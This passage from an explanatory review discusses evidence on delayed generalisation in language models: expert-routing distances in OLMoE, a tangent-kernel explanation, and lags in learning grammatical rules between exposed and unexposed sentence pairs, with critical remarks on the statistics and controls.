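The routes give more direct evidence of the model's internal changes. For each text and layer, Li and colleagues listed experts from the most heavily used down until the list accounted for 70% of the routing weight. The distance between two routes is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, while another uses 3 and 5 and then 9 and 2, the distance is two, because the first layer needs one deletion and the second needs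 one substitution.

Early in pretraining, the model routed nearly all texts through the same experts. Routes then diverged, and after the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes within that group became more alike again. They converged most in the early layers but grew further apart in the final layer. The distance between routes for mathematics and routes for code rose and fell with no consistent trend, so the convergence within groups was not part of a general shift towards using the same experts for all texts.

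The correlation between route distance and test accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 across domains. Li and colleagues left out checkpoints from before accuracy began its steady rise, which left very few. The reported rank correlations are consistent with only four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

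Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In a simplified model with one layer, the similarity of two inputs is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_j g_j(x)\,g_j(x')\,K_j(x, x'),$$

where $g_j$ is the weight that the router gives to expert j, and $K_j$ is that expert's own tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts treat them alike. With two experts and every $K_j$ equal to 1, two inputs that both have routing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a similarity of 0.82. If the second input has the weights reversed, the similarity falls to 0.18.

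The proof links a lower effective dimension of this kernel (calculated with a different formula from the participation ratio) to a better bound on test error. It assumes a fixed router and lazy experts, so it can compare one fixed set of routes with another but can't explain why routes change during training or why generalisation is delayed.

### Shared routes and specialised experts

Texts in the same domain can take similar routes even when no expert specialises in that domain. If all mathematics texts use experts 1 and 2, and all code uses experts 3 and 4, the distance between routes within each domain is zero, and each expert serves only one domain. If all texts of both kinds use experts 1 and 2, the distance within each domain is still zero, but neither expert is specialised for mathematics or code. OLMoE's nearly identical routes early in pretraining resemble the second case.

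Comparing the routes for mathematics and code helps rule out complete sharing of experts, but it doesn't show what any expert does. If mathematics uses experts 1 and 2 while code uses experts 1 and 3, the routes differ even though both use expert 1. Measuring specialisation would require recording which kinds of text each expert processes, much like examining the columns of the activation matrix instead of the rows. Even a specialised expert could contain many unspecialised units.

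Router weights also settled more than twice as fast as expert weights, by Li and colleagues' measure. Two texts can therefore keep the same route while the experts along it continue to change, and route distance would not reflect those changes.

### Delays on single grammatical rules

Muckatira and colleagues tried to build a closer equivalent of a training and test split. They trained small language models (35 to 130 million parameters) for 2,000 steps on ordinary web text. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. They counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

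They extracted the shortest phrase in each sentence that contains both the detail and the words needed to judge it. A pair counted as exposed if either of its phrases had appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. Even for an unexposed pair, the model may have seen the grammatical rule many times in other phrases.

For five grammatical phenomena, the main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before it did on unexposed pairs. The lag was short for regular subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles. As in OLMoE, the delay depended on what the model was learning, with no single transition for the whole network.

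Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long, so the number of pairs in each group doesn't explain the result. But the random divisions don't control for word frequency. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn to handle sooner even if it has memorised nothing. A sixth phenomenon met the initial selection criteria but had no lag in any of three runs, and Muckatira and colleagues excluded it from the main analysis.

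To study the activations, they subtracted the final-layer vector for each ungrammatical sentence from the vector for its grammatical partner, then averaged these differences over the exposed pairs to get a direction. After the model had generalised, this direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs better than before. So exposed and unexposed sentences came to share at least some grammatical signal.

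The differences also spread over more directions, whereas effective dimension fell in Kazanskii's networks for modular addition. The two results concern different things, because Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the average difference before counting directions, which removes the part that all pairs share. If correcting the grammar always moved the activations by the same vector, the count would be zero even if the model represented the rule perfectly. The larger number of directions therefore reflects variation between pairs, which may come from the particular words and contexts in which the model applies the rule.
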